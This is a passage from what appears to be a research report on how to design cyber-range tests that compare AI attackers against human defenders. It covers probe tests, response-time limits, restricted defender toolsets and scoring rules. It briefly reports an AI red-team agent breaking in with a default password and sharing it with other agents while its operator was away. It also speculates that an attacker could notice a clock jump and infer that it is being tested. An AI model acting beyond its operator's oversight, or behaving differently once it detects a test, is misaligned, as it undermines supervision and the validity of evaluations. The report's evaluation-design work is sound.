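Other researchers have given people two options. *Cyber Security* describes a game in which 162 students played either hackers, who decided each turn whether to attack, or analysts, who decided whether to defend. In *Security under Uncertainty*, Moisan and Gonzalez (2017) randomly assigned 927 online participants to defend against one of three computer attackers for 100 rounds. Each round, participants chose whether to watch the network. They lost 2 points if they watched and no attack came, and 10 if an attack came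 while they weren't watching. If they were watching when an attack came, they had a 65% chance of gaining 10 points and a 35% chance of losing 10.

The "random" attacker struck in half the rounds, whatever the defender did. The "adaptive" attacker tracked the defender's past choices and picked the best reply to them. The "minimax" attacker struck in two rounds out of fifteen on average. At that rate, the defender's expected score is the same whether they watch or not.

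| Attacker | Rounds in which people watched | How often people switched |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82% | 14% |
| Adaptive | 67% | 36% |
| Minimax | 47% | 20% |

People with only two options still treated the three attackers very differently, even though nobody had told them which one they faced. A person with one button can likewise respond to the attacker, choose between reasonable moments to act, and learn, but she has almost no scope for unforeseen actions. So a tester can't judge how adaptive a defence is by checking whether it includes a human or by counting the commands available to the defender.

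### Forty rounds against a learning attacker

The 40-round game that Aref and colleagues ran with 80 online workers shows why scores alone can fail to reveal whether defenders are adapting.

In each round, the worker protected one of six points on a simulated cloud network while the attacker chose one to attack. Half of the workers saw a table of payoffs and, after each round, what the attacker had done. The other half also saw forecasts of the attacker's movements, based on a model of how it made decisions. The forecasts didn't include a recommendation about which point to protect.

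Workers were more likely to protect the same point again after a successful defence than after a failure. Those with forecasts did so 36% of the time after a success and 13% after a failure, compared with 27% and 8% for those without forecasts. Someone choosing at random among six points would repeat a choice about 17% of the time. The automated defenders in the same game showed no comparable pattern.

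This is responsiveness, but it may be very simple. People may feel losses more strongly than gains, which would make them reluctant to return to a point where they had just failed. They may also have followed the rule "stay after a win, move after a loss", which a script could implement in one line. Aref and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. Everyone also faced the same kind of attacker, so the experiment can't show whether people would have played differently against another kind.

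The score was the share of the network's data, weighted by value, that stayed safe in each round. The attacker could compromise at most one point per round, so most of the data was safe whatever the defender did. If all six points had been equally valuable, a defender who guessed wrong every time would have scored 0.83, one who guessed at random about 0.86, and a perfect defender 1. The real values were unequal, which shifts these figures, but the scores still fell in a narrow range near the top.

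Workers with forecasts averaged 0.859 and workers without them averaged 0.853. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.006 to 0.019, so the forecasts produced no reliable overall gain. *Human-AI Collaboration in Cloud Security* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2025), an earlier account of this work, had concluded that the forecasts improved protection. Workers with forecasts did seem to follow the attacker's choices more closely, though the researchers judged this by eye and didn't test it. If that impression is right, the forecasts changed workers' choices but had little effect on their average score.

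The two groups may also have differed from the start, because the researchers didn't assign workers at random. They posted the two versions as separate jobs on the same morning, and workers did whichever one they accepted. Workers with forecasts finished sooner, in 378 seconds on average compared with 460, perhaps because they thought more efficiently or because they stopped thinking and followed the numbers. The task is also very different from a shift in a SOC, since it involved only about eight minutes of guessing among six points.

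A cyber range can compress its scores in the same way. If every attacker collects 80 of the 100 points before the first alert, the defender can affect only the remaining 20.

### A probe test

Testers can measure responsiveness more directly by showing comparable teams two attacks that are identical up to a certain point, then comparing what the teams do once the attacks differ.

In both versions of the payroll attack, the intruder uses the backup account to log in to the file server at 10:30 and sets off the same alert. In version 1, it then starts copying hundreds of files to the workstation. In version 2, it lists the contents of a few folders and then shows no further activity. The organisers record whether each team isolates the file server in the next fifteen minutes.

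The organisers should replay a recorded attack up to the fork rather than use a live AI attacker, which rarely does the same thing twice. They should put the fork early or start every team from the same saved state, since a team that had already disabled the backup account would never reach the fork. Each team should see only one version, assigned at random, because a team that had seen both would recognise the trick.

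Suppose 20 teams see each version under free play. Of those that see the copying, 18 isolate the server, while only 6 do so when the intruder goes quiet. One way to express the difference is to ask how much a team's action reveals about which version it saw. Someone who knows nothing about the action has a 50–50 guess, which is one bit of uncertainty. The information in the action is:

*information = H(all teams) − average of H(version 1) and H(version 2)*

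Here *H* measures how mixed a group's choices are. If a share *p* of the group isolates the server, then *H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). *H* is 0 if everybody does the same thing and 1 if the group splits evenly.

Of the 40 teams, 24 (60%) isolated the server, which gives an *H* of 0.971. For version 1 the share is 90% and *H* is 0.469; for version 2 they are 30% and 0.881. The two *H* values average 0.675, so the information is 0.971 − 0.675, or about 0.30 bits. If the teams had ignored the difference between the versions, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about once in 4,000 tests.

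Now suppose the organisers run the test again with 40 new teams and a tight limit of two minutes for each response. Hardly any teams have time to look at what the intruder is doing, so nearly all take the safe option and isolate the server. All 20 teams do so in version 1, and 19 of 20 do in version 2. The information falls to about 0.03 bits, and even that isn't evidence that teams responded to the intruder, because a single team out of 40 acting differently gives the same figure whichever version it saw. The limit has removed practically all of the responsiveness at this fork.

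The two-minute deadline may not have had the same effect at other forks. It would matter less if the sign of an attack were obvious, such as a ransom note on the screen. A tester should therefore try several forks that cover the kinds of decisions defenders face in a full session.

#### A near-probe with 120 people

*Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games* (Prebot, Du and Gonzalez, 2023) describes an experiment close to this design. Its game for human players used the same scenario as the CAGE challenge, with seven machines. At each step a player could monitor the whole network, analyse one machine, remove an intruder from it or restore it. The researchers randomly assigned 120 online participants to play seven games of 25 steps against either Meander or the direct attacker, which they called Beeline.

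For about the first eight steps, Beeline and Meander attacked the same targets in the same order. Then Beeline went for the operational server while Meander wandered. During the first ten steps, the actions of players facing Beeline did not differ significantly from those of players facing Meander. In steps 11 to 25, players facing Beeline monitored more and those facing Meander removed intruders more, and both differences were highly significant.

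When the researchers averaged each player's actions over whole games, they found no significant effect of the attacker on any of the four actions. The players' responsiveness appeared only when the researchers separated the steps before and after the fork, which is a good reason to look for it after the fork on a cyber range.

A real probe would compare only the first action after the fork. In this experiment, however, the two attackers kept diverging for fifteen steps. By step 20, the players faced different networks with different machines under attack, partly because of their own earlier choices.

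### What the bits leave out

A branching script could beat every human team in the probe test. If it has one branch for copying and another for going quiet, it isolates the server in all 20 runs of version 1 and in none of version 2. Its action reveals the version every time, so it scores a full bit. The automated defenders in CAGE Challenge 2 had some of this ability. One used mostly a single type of decoy against B-line and a broad range against Meander.

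| Defence | Isolated in version 1 | Isolated in version 2 | Information about the attacker | Variation left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free play | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.30 bits | 0.68 bits |
| Tight limit | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 0.03 bits | 0.14 bits |
| Branching script | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The last column is the average of the two separate values of *H*. It measures how much teams still differ after seeing the same thing, so it's a natural starting point for measuring discretion, but it also counts random variation. The script correctly scores zero, but twenty teams that each tossed a coin would score close to one bit without exercising any judgement.

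The organisers therefore also need to know which of the differing choices were reasonable. They could show experienced analysts each team's response and the evidence it had at the time, and ask whether the response was defensible. The analysts shouldn't know how the session ended, because a risky choice looks wiser once it has succeeded. If they accept both isolating and waiting in version 2, the 14–6 split there reflects discretion. If they think that leaving the server connected in version 1 was indefensible, the two teams that did so made a mistake, and a limit could prevent it without restricting reasonable judgement.

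Measuring unforeseen actions requires a different method. Before any session, the organisers can list every response they expect at each stage and seal the list. Afterwards, reviewers use the logs to count the actions that were not on the list and that changed what the attacker could do next. The second condition excludes unforeseen actions that had no effect on the attack, such as an analyst switching off an unrelated printer in a panic. A short list raises every team's count, so the organisers should use the same list for sessions with and without limits on the defenders.

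The interactive games reveal little about this part of adaptivity. Their designers listed all the possible actions in advance, so a player can surprise them only with the order or timing. In the game that Prebot and colleagues used, people with more background in cybersecurity tended to lose slightly more points, and they spent more of their steps analysing machines. A professional's habit of investigating first may not help in a game of 25 steps. *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* reports that a program built on a theory of how people decide from experience made choices similar to those of human players in this kind of game, where players have only four actions and are much easier to imitate than people defending a whole network.

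Learning within a session is simpler to check. The organisers can have the attacker use the same trick twice, an hour apart, and see whether the team responds faster or better the second time. The results of Prebot and colleagues suggest checking this separately for each attacker. Over seven games, players' losses fell significantly against Beeline but not against Meander, probably because Beeline was easier to predict. Beeline did much more damage at first, but by the end people facing it did about as well as those facing Meander. Balancing the order of sessions can't correct for this unequal learning. Each player faced the same attacker in all seven games, so the experiment can't show how much their learning would have helped against a different one.

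### When judgement looks like noise

Adaptivity affects the score even when testers measure it separately. Discretion leads teams to respond differently to the same attack, which adds some variation to the noise term that testers want to reduce. Responsiveness, which is changing the response when the attack changes, can contribute to the real difference between two attackers that testers want to keep. The same limit on defenders often reduces both discretion and responsiveness.

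The numbers from the probe test show how serious this problem can be. Suppose attacker A always behaves as in version 1 and attacker B as in version 2, the two are otherwise equal, and isolating the server lowers an attacker's score by 20 points. Under free play, 90% of teams isolate the server against A, so A loses 18 points on average. Only 30% do so against B, so B loses 6 on average. B finishes 12 points ahead because it gives defenders less reason to act, and that skill does make an attacker more dangerous.

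Teams also vary in what they do against each attacker, which adds a variance of 36 to A's score and 84 to B's (20² × 0.9 × 0.1 and 20² × 0.3 × 0.7). If a team's two choices are independent, the variance of the difference is 120. Under the tight limit, this variance drops to 19, so the results look far more consistent. But A now loses 20 points and B loses 19, a difference of 1 point.

The limit kept 16% of the variance and 8% of the difference. By the earlier rule, it needed to keep 40% of the difference to be worth having. Using this part of the score alone, a tester would need about 7 teams to detect B's advantage under free play and about 150 under the limit.

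Attackers can also differ in how well they exploit the defenders' reactions. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) shows in theory how an attacker that pretends to have different goals can teach a learning defender the wrong defence. An AI attacker might do something similar by noisily probing the email server before attacking the payroll database. It would gain nothing from this on a range where defenders can't shift their attention to the email server.

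Moisan and Gonzalez found that the amount of information defenders have can create or hide a gap between attackers. In one condition, they replaced the gamble on a watched attack with its average value, a guaranteed gain of 3 points. Defenders scored about the same against the random attacker (159 points) as against the adaptive one (163), so a tester using only this condition would have rated the two attackers as equals. When defenders didn't know the odds of the gamble, their average score against the adaptive attacker fell to 107, while the uncertainty made no significant difference against the random one.

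Some of the defenders' responsiveness should still be left out of the comparison. For example, if defenders recognise one model because it gives all its temporary files the same odd name, they will catch it sooner, but whoever runs the attacker could fix that with one line of instructions. The organisers have to decide which signs count as part of the attacker's ability, preferably before they see the results.

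Discretion adds noise only where the choice affects the result. In Moisan and Gonzalez's game, people differed more in how often they watched against the minimax attacker than against either of the other attackers, yet their final scores differed least against it, because neither option was better. Kiely and colleagues found something similar among the best automated defenders. One relied on finding and removing the intruder and another on decoys, and their scores were almost identical in 30-step games against B-line. In 100-step games, the better defender depended on the attacker. The one that used decoys did better against B-line, and the other did better against Meander.

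Organisers who want to reduce noise should therefore find out which of the defenders' choices affect the score before they restrict any. They can leave a choice free if it makes little difference. The best candidate for a limit is a choice that affects the score and varies between teams but is unrelated to what the attacker does.

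## Response-time budgets: deadlines, enforced delays and limited working hours

A team's response time seems worth limiting because it can determine whether the payroll data gets out, and it varies for reasons unrelated to the attacker, such as whether the analyst is at lunch. But some of the variation comes from the attacker's stealth, which testers want to measure. A quiet intruder leaves ambiguous alerts that take longer to understand. A good limit on time, or response-time budget, evens out differences in analysts' availability without hiding the difference between a quiet attacker and a loud one.

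### Four rules about time

A *deadline* gives defenders a fixed time, say ten minutes, to decide what to do about each alert. It prevents the slowest responses, such as leaving an alert unread for an hour, but defenders can still make any decision on the evidence they gather in time. The alert software can enforce the deadline with a countdown, but the organisers must choose what happens when time runs out. If the alert closes, a team that is still reading it loses the chance to respond, whereas if the software isolates the machine, a team can contain the intruder by doing nothing.

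A *minimum delay* holds back the fast teams instead. Suppose no containment takes effect until 20 minutes after the first alert. Teams that decide before then all act at minute 20, so differences in speed among them stop mattering. A team that decides later acts at once. The early teams can read logs while they wait, and the organisers should let them amend their orders, because by minute 20 the intruder may have left the workstation they wanted to isolate. To enforce the delay, the organisers can route every containment command through software that holds it until the time is up. They also have to block ways around this software, since an analyst with an administrator's password could log in to a machine and shut it down directly.

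Another version delays every order by 20 minutes, however late the order comes. This imitates a slow approval process but preserves all the differences in speed between teams, so it does little to make results more repeatable.

An *allowance of hours* caps total working time, for example at 12 analyst-hours over a 16-hour attack. It removes differences in staffing and in willingness to stay late, and the console can enforce it by counting analysts' logged-in time. Defenders choose when to use the hours and how many to keep in reserve. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018), which simulates alert handling in a security centre, includes such a reserve. Analysts normally spend 80% of a shift on alerts. In an emergency, the manager draws first on the other 20%, then on managers' own time, then on staff who are on call.

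An attacker could try to waste the defenders' limited hours. *RADAMS* (2021) models attacks that overload the people who inspect alerts, and an AI attacker could have much the same effect by setting off forty false alarms in one morning. If one AI model uses this tactic and another doesn't, limiting the defenders' hours reveals a real difference between the two models.

With *pauses or turns*, the attacker's clock stops while the defenders think. The software that runs the AI attacker withholds the result of its last command until the team finishes. Slow and fast teams then have the same opportunity to act, and both can investigate as thoroughly as they like. Pausing is the easiest of these rules to enforce, but it changes the contest the most.

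### Twelve minutes and forty minutes

Suppose attacker A reaches the payroll database 12 minutes after the first alert and attacker B reaches it after 40 minutes, if nobody stops them. With no time limits imposed, ten teams would contain either attacker after 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 14, 18, 25, 35 and 50 minutes. These times are invented, and for simplicity any containment ends the attack.

With no delay, A beats the five slowest teams and B beats only the slowest. A 5-minute delay holds up the two fastest teams by a minute or two without changing any outcome. A 20-minute delay makes the seven fastest teams act at minute 20, which is too late to stop A, but B is only half done by then. With a 60-minute delay, both attackers finish long before any team can act.

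| Minimum delay | Teams that A beats | Teams that B beats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 4 |
| 5 minutes | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 4 |
| 20 minutes | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 |
| 60 minutes | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |

By the earlier rule, the 20-minute delay is an excellent limit. It multiplies the difference between A and B by 2.25 and cuts the variance of the paired difference from 0.24 to 0.09. The number of teams given by the formula falls from 12 to 1. The formula is unreliable for such small numbers, but the comparison has clearly become easier.

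Ranking the attackers has become easier partly because the defenders now have little effect on the outcome. Attacker A wins before the defenders are allowed to respond, so its ten sessions would have ended the same way without them. The tester could have got almost the same ranking by running the attackers undefended and checking which one finished within 20 minutes.

The delay also separates two attackers only if one needs less time than the delay and the other needs more. Suppose a third attacker, C, needs 19 minutes. With no delay, C beats three teams and A beats five. With a 20-minute delay, both beat all ten and look equally good.

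The choice of delay can reverse the ranking of two attackers. Suppose an erratic attacker finishes in 10 minutes in half of its runs and takes 70 minutes in the others, and every defending team is ready to act as soon as the delay ends. The erratic attacker wins half of its sessions whether the delay is 20 or 60 minutes, while attacker B wins none of its sessions with the 20-minute delay and all of them with the 60-minute delay.

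How long an attack takes also depends on the defence. In one scenario in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an AI defender running Claude Opus 4.6 tripled the attacker's time to compromise, to 12 hours and 9 minutes, mainly by changing passwords before the attacker could use them. A weaker AI defender made no measurable difference. If an enforced delay applies to isolating machines and disabling accounts but not to changing passwords, a good team can use the wait to change passwords and slow the attacker. Organisers therefore need to list in advance which actions the delay covers.

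### Room for error in the timing

An AI attacker's finishing time usually varies from run to run. If an attacker takes 12 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, it will take longer than a 20-minute delay in fewer than one run in 200, assuming a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 10 minutes, it will take longer than the delay in about one run in five. A fixed delay therefore gives repeatable results only if the gap between the delay and the attacker's average finishing time is large compared with the variation in that time.

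*BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) explains some of its results in a similar way. The researchers ran seven prepared attack sequences on two live cyber ranges. Both defenders were automated. One followed fixed rules, and the other added a language model that weighed evidence across machines and over time. Both checked for signs of attack every second, while the attacker waited between steps for a period the researchers set, from 1 to 60 seconds.

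In three of the sequences, both defenders contained the attacker completely, and the researchers ran each only once per defender. They argue that one run was enough because the gap between detection and the attacker's next step was large relative to the random variation in timing. They ran the other four sequences three times per defender, and the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation below 0.02.

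The argument is plausible for two of the three sequences, where the attacker waited 5 and 30 seconds. In the third it waited only 1 second, the same length as the defenders' cycle. The researchers designed this sequence as a race, in which the attacker tried to turn a forged certificate into a lasting credential before the defence blocked the certificate. The defence won, but one win doesn't show how often it would win again.

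The waits also affected what the test measured. In another sequence, the attacker kept returning with a stolen password, and the researchers gave the defenders 30 seconds between attempts so that a failure would show that a defender couldn't remember what it had already tried, not just that it was slow. This is a sensible use of timing, but the attacker couldn't adapt its tactics to the defenders, whereas real AI attackers can.

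Human defenders would need an AI attacker to wait much longer between steps to have the same room for error. If a team takes ten minutes to do what these programs do in a second, waits of 5 to 30 defensive cycles become waits of 50 minutes to five hours.

### What a deadline does to judgement

Nobody appears to have given security analysts different deadlines and measured how well they handled a live attack. Two experiments come fairly close. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), people sorted simulated alerts, 50% of which were false for one group and 86% for the other. The researchers measured how long people took but didn't set a time limit.

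Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, asked people to monitor a simulated security dashboard across three screens. Performance improved over time in trials where pace and difficulty stayed at their maximum, and declined in trials where both rose from minimum to maximum. An AI attacker that starts quietly and then speeds up might cause a similar decline in defenders' performance. However, the task was also getting harder in the trials where performance declined, so the change of pace may have had little to do with it.

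Research in other fields suggests that deadlines make people faster and less thorough. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people under high time pressure responded faster but detected less. A moderately reliable automated aid didn't make up for the loss in detection, which matters for a range because alert software is often only moderately reliable. The review *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019) describes an experiment in which software testers under time pressure worked more efficiently but less effectively. In another experiment, on buying software, people under pressure focused on the broad topics and spent less effort on details. The analyst in the payroll example relied on a detail, that backups run at night, to catch her intruder.

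A generous deadline may affect teams' decisions even if nearly every team meets it. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* compared people who took a reasoning test with no time limit, with 20 minutes and with 10. Most people could finish comfortably in 20 minutes, but accuracy was about a third of a standard deviation lower than with no limit. Cutting the time further to 10 minutes had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant.

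#### Deadlines that bind unequally

A deadline can also affect the results for some attackers more than for others. In *Decoding target discriminability and time pressure using eye and head movement features*, time pressure changed search times more when the targets were hard to tell apart. If the same is true of alerts, a deadline will affect defenders more against a quiet attacker than against a loud one, and the quiet attacker's advantage might be larger than it would be without the deadline.

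Teams also differ in how much time they need. In the *RADAMS* model, this depends on the operator's expertise and the complexity of the alert. Ten minutes may be more than a senior analyst needs but only enough for a junior one to read half the log. *Time pressure and reward value’s influence on visual search performance and behavior* describes experiments that dealt with this by basing each person's time limit on their speed without one. Organisers could time each team on practice alerts without a limit, then allow it, say, twice its median time.

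Teams can have different deadlines in bounded free play, as long as each team's deadline is the same for every attacker. If every team faces both attackers, a team's general slowness already cancels out when the attackers are compared. A tailored deadline still helps because it stops slower teams from rushing to isolate everything, as the teams with the two-minute limit did.

### Attackers that outrun people and attackers that outlast them

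Security companies measure "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to get from the first machine to a second. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. According to SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate*, the fastest quarter of intrusions in 2025 reached data theft within 72 minutes, compared with 285 a year earlier, and a simulated AI-assisted attack took 25 minutes. Criminals also save time by specialising, with one group breaking in and handing over to another. The median time before that handover fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of the security company Mandiant (Kutscher, 2026).

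Nobody can read an alert, consider it and respond in 27 seconds. Against an attacker that fast, a response deadline makes no difference, and a minimum delay only puts the defenders further behind. The organisers could give the attacker a more distant objective, since defenders can still affect the outcome if it has many more steps to complete. They could also let each team set up its own automatic responses before the session. People would still choose the defence, but they would have to do so before seeing the attacker, and would lose much of their ability to adapt.

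Other attacks last far longer than people can keep watch. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. If such a run began at 09:00 against a team that works from nine to five, the attacker would have more than seven hours alone and finish just after midnight. If it began at 17:00, it would finish at about 08:25, before anybody arrived. The organisers have to fix the starting time or balance it between attackers. Otherwise, the ranking could depend on when each run began.

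Watching the whole attack in all 104 free-play sessions from the earlier example would take about 1,600 hours at this length, even with only one analyst on duty at a time. Analysts would also have to hand over to each other, and poor handovers would add noise. Giving them a limited allowance of hours takes less time and is arguably more realistic, since many organisations don't watch their networks closely all night. Starting every session from the same saved position late in the attack saves the most time, but it leaves out any advantage that one attacker would have gained in the earlier stages.

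### Stopping the attacker's clock

Pausing the attacker resolves both mismatches, because people get as long as they need to decide and can go home at night. But the test then no longer measures the attacker's speed. A and B differ only in how long they take after the first alert, so the difference disappears if both must wait at that alert until the defenders have decided what to do.

AI agents can score much higher on a benchmark when their thinking time isn't counted. *Gaia2* (2026) includes timed errands on a simulated phone, such as ordering a cab if colleagues haven't replied within three minutes. With the clock running, Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded on 8.1% of these tasks and GPT-5, at its "high" reasoning setting, on none. When the time the models spent generating their answers wasn't counted, Sonnet rose to 26.7% and GPT-5 to 34.4%, putting GPT-5 ahead. These are 2025 models doing office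 work, but a slow and careful AI attacker could gain in the same way on a range where thinking time isn't counted.

Zheng et al. (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, warn that simulations that stand still while a model thinks can overestimate slow planners. They instead time each decision and then move the simulation forward by the same amount. *GPTNT* (2026) uses a bomb-disposal game in which one player sees the bomb and the other has the manual, and the clock can either pause or keep running while models think. Pausing it separates reasoning accuracy from reasoning speed. With the clock running, none of the five models tested completed any of the ten missions, while the best of ten pairs of people completed six. This comparison is rough because the people could talk, while the models had to write to each other.

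People still adapt when they take turns. In the game that Aref and colleagues ran in rounds, workers changed their choices after wins and losses. But a network, unlike a game with rounds, has many clocks of its own. If the organisers pause only the attacker, backups keep running and logins expire. Boboila and colleagues note that a Kerberos ticket, the temporary pass that a Windows network gives a user, lasts ten hours by default. An attacker paused from five in the evening until nine in the morning could find that its stolen tickets no longer worked. Freezing the whole network would solve that problem, but the defenders could then read stored logs but not examine a running machine. The attacker might also notice the jump in the system clock and conclude that it was in a test.

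Organisers can reduce the distortion from technical breakdowns by pausing the contest. If the company hosting a model has an outage or limits how often the tester can call it, the attacker will look slower than it is. *Gaia2* handled such interruptions by pausing the simulation and then resuming it with a matching time correction. On a cyber range, the defenders would also have to stop work during the pause, or they would get extra time to investigate.

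### Realistic budgets and useful ones

A test meant to show how an attacker would fare in the real world should use real response times, but these vary widely. In the SANS Institute's 2026 survey on attacks that use stolen identities, presented by Greene, 68% of organisations detected such attacks within 24 hours and 55% contained them in that time. An earlier SANS survey (Roddie and Williams, *2023 Survey*, 2023) found that organisations detected 76% of incidents of all kinds within 24 hours. Kutscher reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, and 122 days in cases involving espionage. The water utility in CISA's exercise isolated machines within minutes.

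None of these figures can be used directly as a delay on a cyber range. The survey figures are self-reported, and Mandiant's cover only the incidents it investigates. Most of the figures also measure time from the break-in, whereas a delay on a range starts at the first alert. *Two Can Play That Game* gives a more relevant figure, an acceptable average of one hour to deal with an alert, but it comes from a simulated centre with a normal queue of 1,175 alerts. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) confirms that there is no comparable human baseline and no common measure of the pace of attack and defence.

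A realistic budget may also be useless for ranking attackers. If the organisers allowed no containment for 24 hours, A, B and the median Zero Energy run would all finish unopposed. That result would matter to organisations that take a day to respond, but it wouldn't show which attacker is the most dangerous.

Choosing a delay because it separates the attackers creates the opposite problem. A tester who already knows that A takes 12 minutes and B takes 40 can set the delay to produce a large gap or no gap, and with the erratic attacker can even choose the winner. The organisers should therefore set the delay using practice attackers, and publish it before they run the ones they want to compare. Testing at two or three delays would be safer still, because a reversal would show up in the results, but it would need more teams. With the invented variances used earlier, three delays with a separate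 group of 52 teams each would need 156 teams.

Realism should take priority when the result is a warning to a particular kind of organisation, and separation when the result is a ranking. In both cases, a minimum delay works best when it is short compared with the attack. If one attacker needs two hours after the first alert and another needs six, a 20-minute delay would still remove the differences in speed among the seven fastest teams and leave defenders most of the attack to use their judgement.

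## Restricted toolsets and staged permissions: limits on what defenders may do

In the payroll example, a 20-minute delay only postpones the analyst's responses, but limits on her tools and authority can rule one out entirely, possibly the one she needs.

If every team had to use the same software kit, the defender could probably still do everything she did to stop the intruder. A closed menu would limit her to the responses the designers had listed, and changing the password on the payroll database might not be one of them. The organisers could also allow every response but deduct points for interruptions, so that her team would lose points if she isolated a file server that half the company uses.

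### The same software for every team

Giving all defenders the same tools standardises what they can see and how quickly their commands take effect. They cannot use their own scripts or favourite products, but they can still use tactics that need no special software, such as leaving a file of fake passwords on a server and waiting for somebody to try one.

The Russian security company Positive Technologies restricts defenders' tools in Standoff, its series of attack-and-defence exercises. Standoff 365's *Правила* (2023), the rulebook for the exercises, generally allowed defenders only firewalls, including web application firewalls, and software that gathers logs and raises alerts. Defenders needed the organisers' agreement to use anything else and had to show in advance where each tool would sit on the network.

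Teams that bring their own software may differ in more than skill, because new software can introduce new weaknesses. At the 2026 final of the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where the red team used AI agents, one agent detected that a defending team had installed new software on a machine. The agent found the default password, broke in and shared the password with the other agents while its operator was away, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026).

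A common kit can have the same sort of security hole, though at least every team then has it. In the scenario in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* where the AI defender tripled the attacker's time by changing passwords, the attacker still won. It logged in to the network's monitoring system with the factory password and found one of the defender's new administrator passwords in the recorded commands. A kit with this flaw would favour attackers that try factory passwords, even if every team received the same kit. The organisers should try to break into the kit themselves before the first session.

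Teams also need time to learn the tools, or the test will partly measure who already uses them at work. Standoff's defenders usually get access to the range about a month beforehand. The tools may soon include AI helpers. Positive Technologies plans to add one to its online training range, Standoff Defend, according to *Хакеры-роботы против живых защитников* (Antipov, 2026). It will help analysts write queries and carry out basic operations but leave them to test their own theories about the attack. A tester who wants to compare attackers over several months would have to keep the same version of the helper throughout, since a better one could make later attackers look worse.

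### A closed menu

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, built a game called Cyber Red/Blue in which human players choose responses from a menu. *Cyber Red/Blue and Gamified Military Cyberspace Operations* (Crabtree and Orr, 2019) describes the game's first trials. An automated attacker sent phishing emails to a simulated company. Infected computers sent out more of these emails and eventually began leaking data. The players searched logs and alerts, decided which threats to prioritise, and then saw a list of possible responses with the costs and benefits of each.

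The players could block emails with certain features, take a computer off the network, examine it, wipe it or bring it back. Each choice affected the company's work. Taking an infected email server offline, for instance, stopped all the email the company depended on. In one game, the players examined an infected computer but didn't block any more emails. The infection spread, the attacker stole data, and eventually the infection reached the email server through an email administrator's computer.

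A menu of actions makes responses much easier to compare, because "isolate this computer" has the same effect whoever chooses it. Players can still respond to the attacker and use some discretion, but they can't take actions the designers didn't foresee. Crabtree and Orr's players asked for ways to strengthen the network before attacks arrived, which the game didn't offer. Designers can hardly avoid a menu in a simulation, because they have to program the effect of each action, but they can avoid one on a cyber range with real machines.

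The trials also suggest that a menu may restrict the wrong part of the job. Players spent most of their time working out what the logs meant, then chose and acted quickly. If teams differ mainly in how well they read logs, a menu will remove little of the variation between them but still rule out good responses. By the earlier rule, a menu that removes only a tenth of the variance is worth having only if it preserves at least about 95% of the difference between two attackers.

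The trials can't show how much variation a menu removes, because different teams faced different tests. The researchers slowed the attack and increased the number of alerts from one game to the next so that players could finish within an hour. The players also commented mostly on the artificial tools, and Crabtree and Orr warned that such tools could teach people the wrong lessons.

Organisers who want a menu of actions could add a blank line where a team can write one that isn't listed. A referee would decide whether the action was possible and how long it would take, much as Verdy's umpires did in free Kriegsspiel. This would allow some actions the organisers hadn't foreseen, but differences between referees would affect the results.

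### A price instead of a ban

Some competitions allow any defence but deduct points when a team's services stop working. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, studied 23 matches under such a rule. Each team had two AI agents, one defending its machine and one attacking the opponents' identical machine. All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. In each 15-minute match, a team could earn up to 300 points by capturing secret files, called flags, from the opponents' machine, and up to 200 by keeping its own services running.

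The defence looked much better before the researchers took those services into account. Across the 46 team entries, they counted defensive success in three ways and compared it with how often attackers got in:

| Result | Share of team entries |
|---|---|
| Defender fixed at least one weakness | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a weakness and kept services fully available | 23.9% |
| Defender did both, and no intruder got in | 15.2% |
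| Attacker got into the opponents' machine | 28.3% |

Defenders beat attackers by a statistically significant margin on the loosest count, but there was no significant difference on the stricter counts. More than half of the teams that fixed a weakness also lost some availability, sometimes through an unrelated mistake such as breaking the remote login service. All of these teams would have counted as successful defenders in a test that ignored availability.

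The uptime rule also affected who won. Twelve matches ended in draws, most often with both teams keeping their services up and capturing nothing. Of the 11 matches with a winner, only three were decided by captured flags. In one draw, a team earned 100 points for a flag but lost 100 for availability, and so tied with a team that had captured nothing. Organisers who want to rank AI attackers should therefore report how far the attacker got separately from how much the defenders broke. Both figures matter because an attacker that provokes defenders into shutting down their own company has done real damage.

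Nobody can repeat these matches, since Hack The Box, the company that hosted them, has discontinued the platform, as *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* points out.

#### How the price changes the comparison

The price determines how sure a defender must be before acting. Suppose the theft of the payroll data costs the analyst's team 100 points, and isolating the file server would certainly prevent it but cause a 30-minute outage. If *p* is the probability she gives to a real attack, isolating the server is worthwhile when:

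*p > cost of the outage ÷ cost of the theft*

At 2 points per minute, the defender loses 60 points from the outage, so she should act only if she is more than 60% sure. At 1 point per minute, the threshold falls to 30%.

Suppose a noisy attacker leaves enough evidence to make the defender 80% sure of an attack, and a quiet one only 40%. If each minute of outage loses her 1 point, she should act against both. At 2 points per minute she should act only against the noisy attacker, and at 3 against neither, because the outage would lose her 90 points. The organisers can therefore create or remove a gap between the same two attackers by changing one number in the scoring rules.

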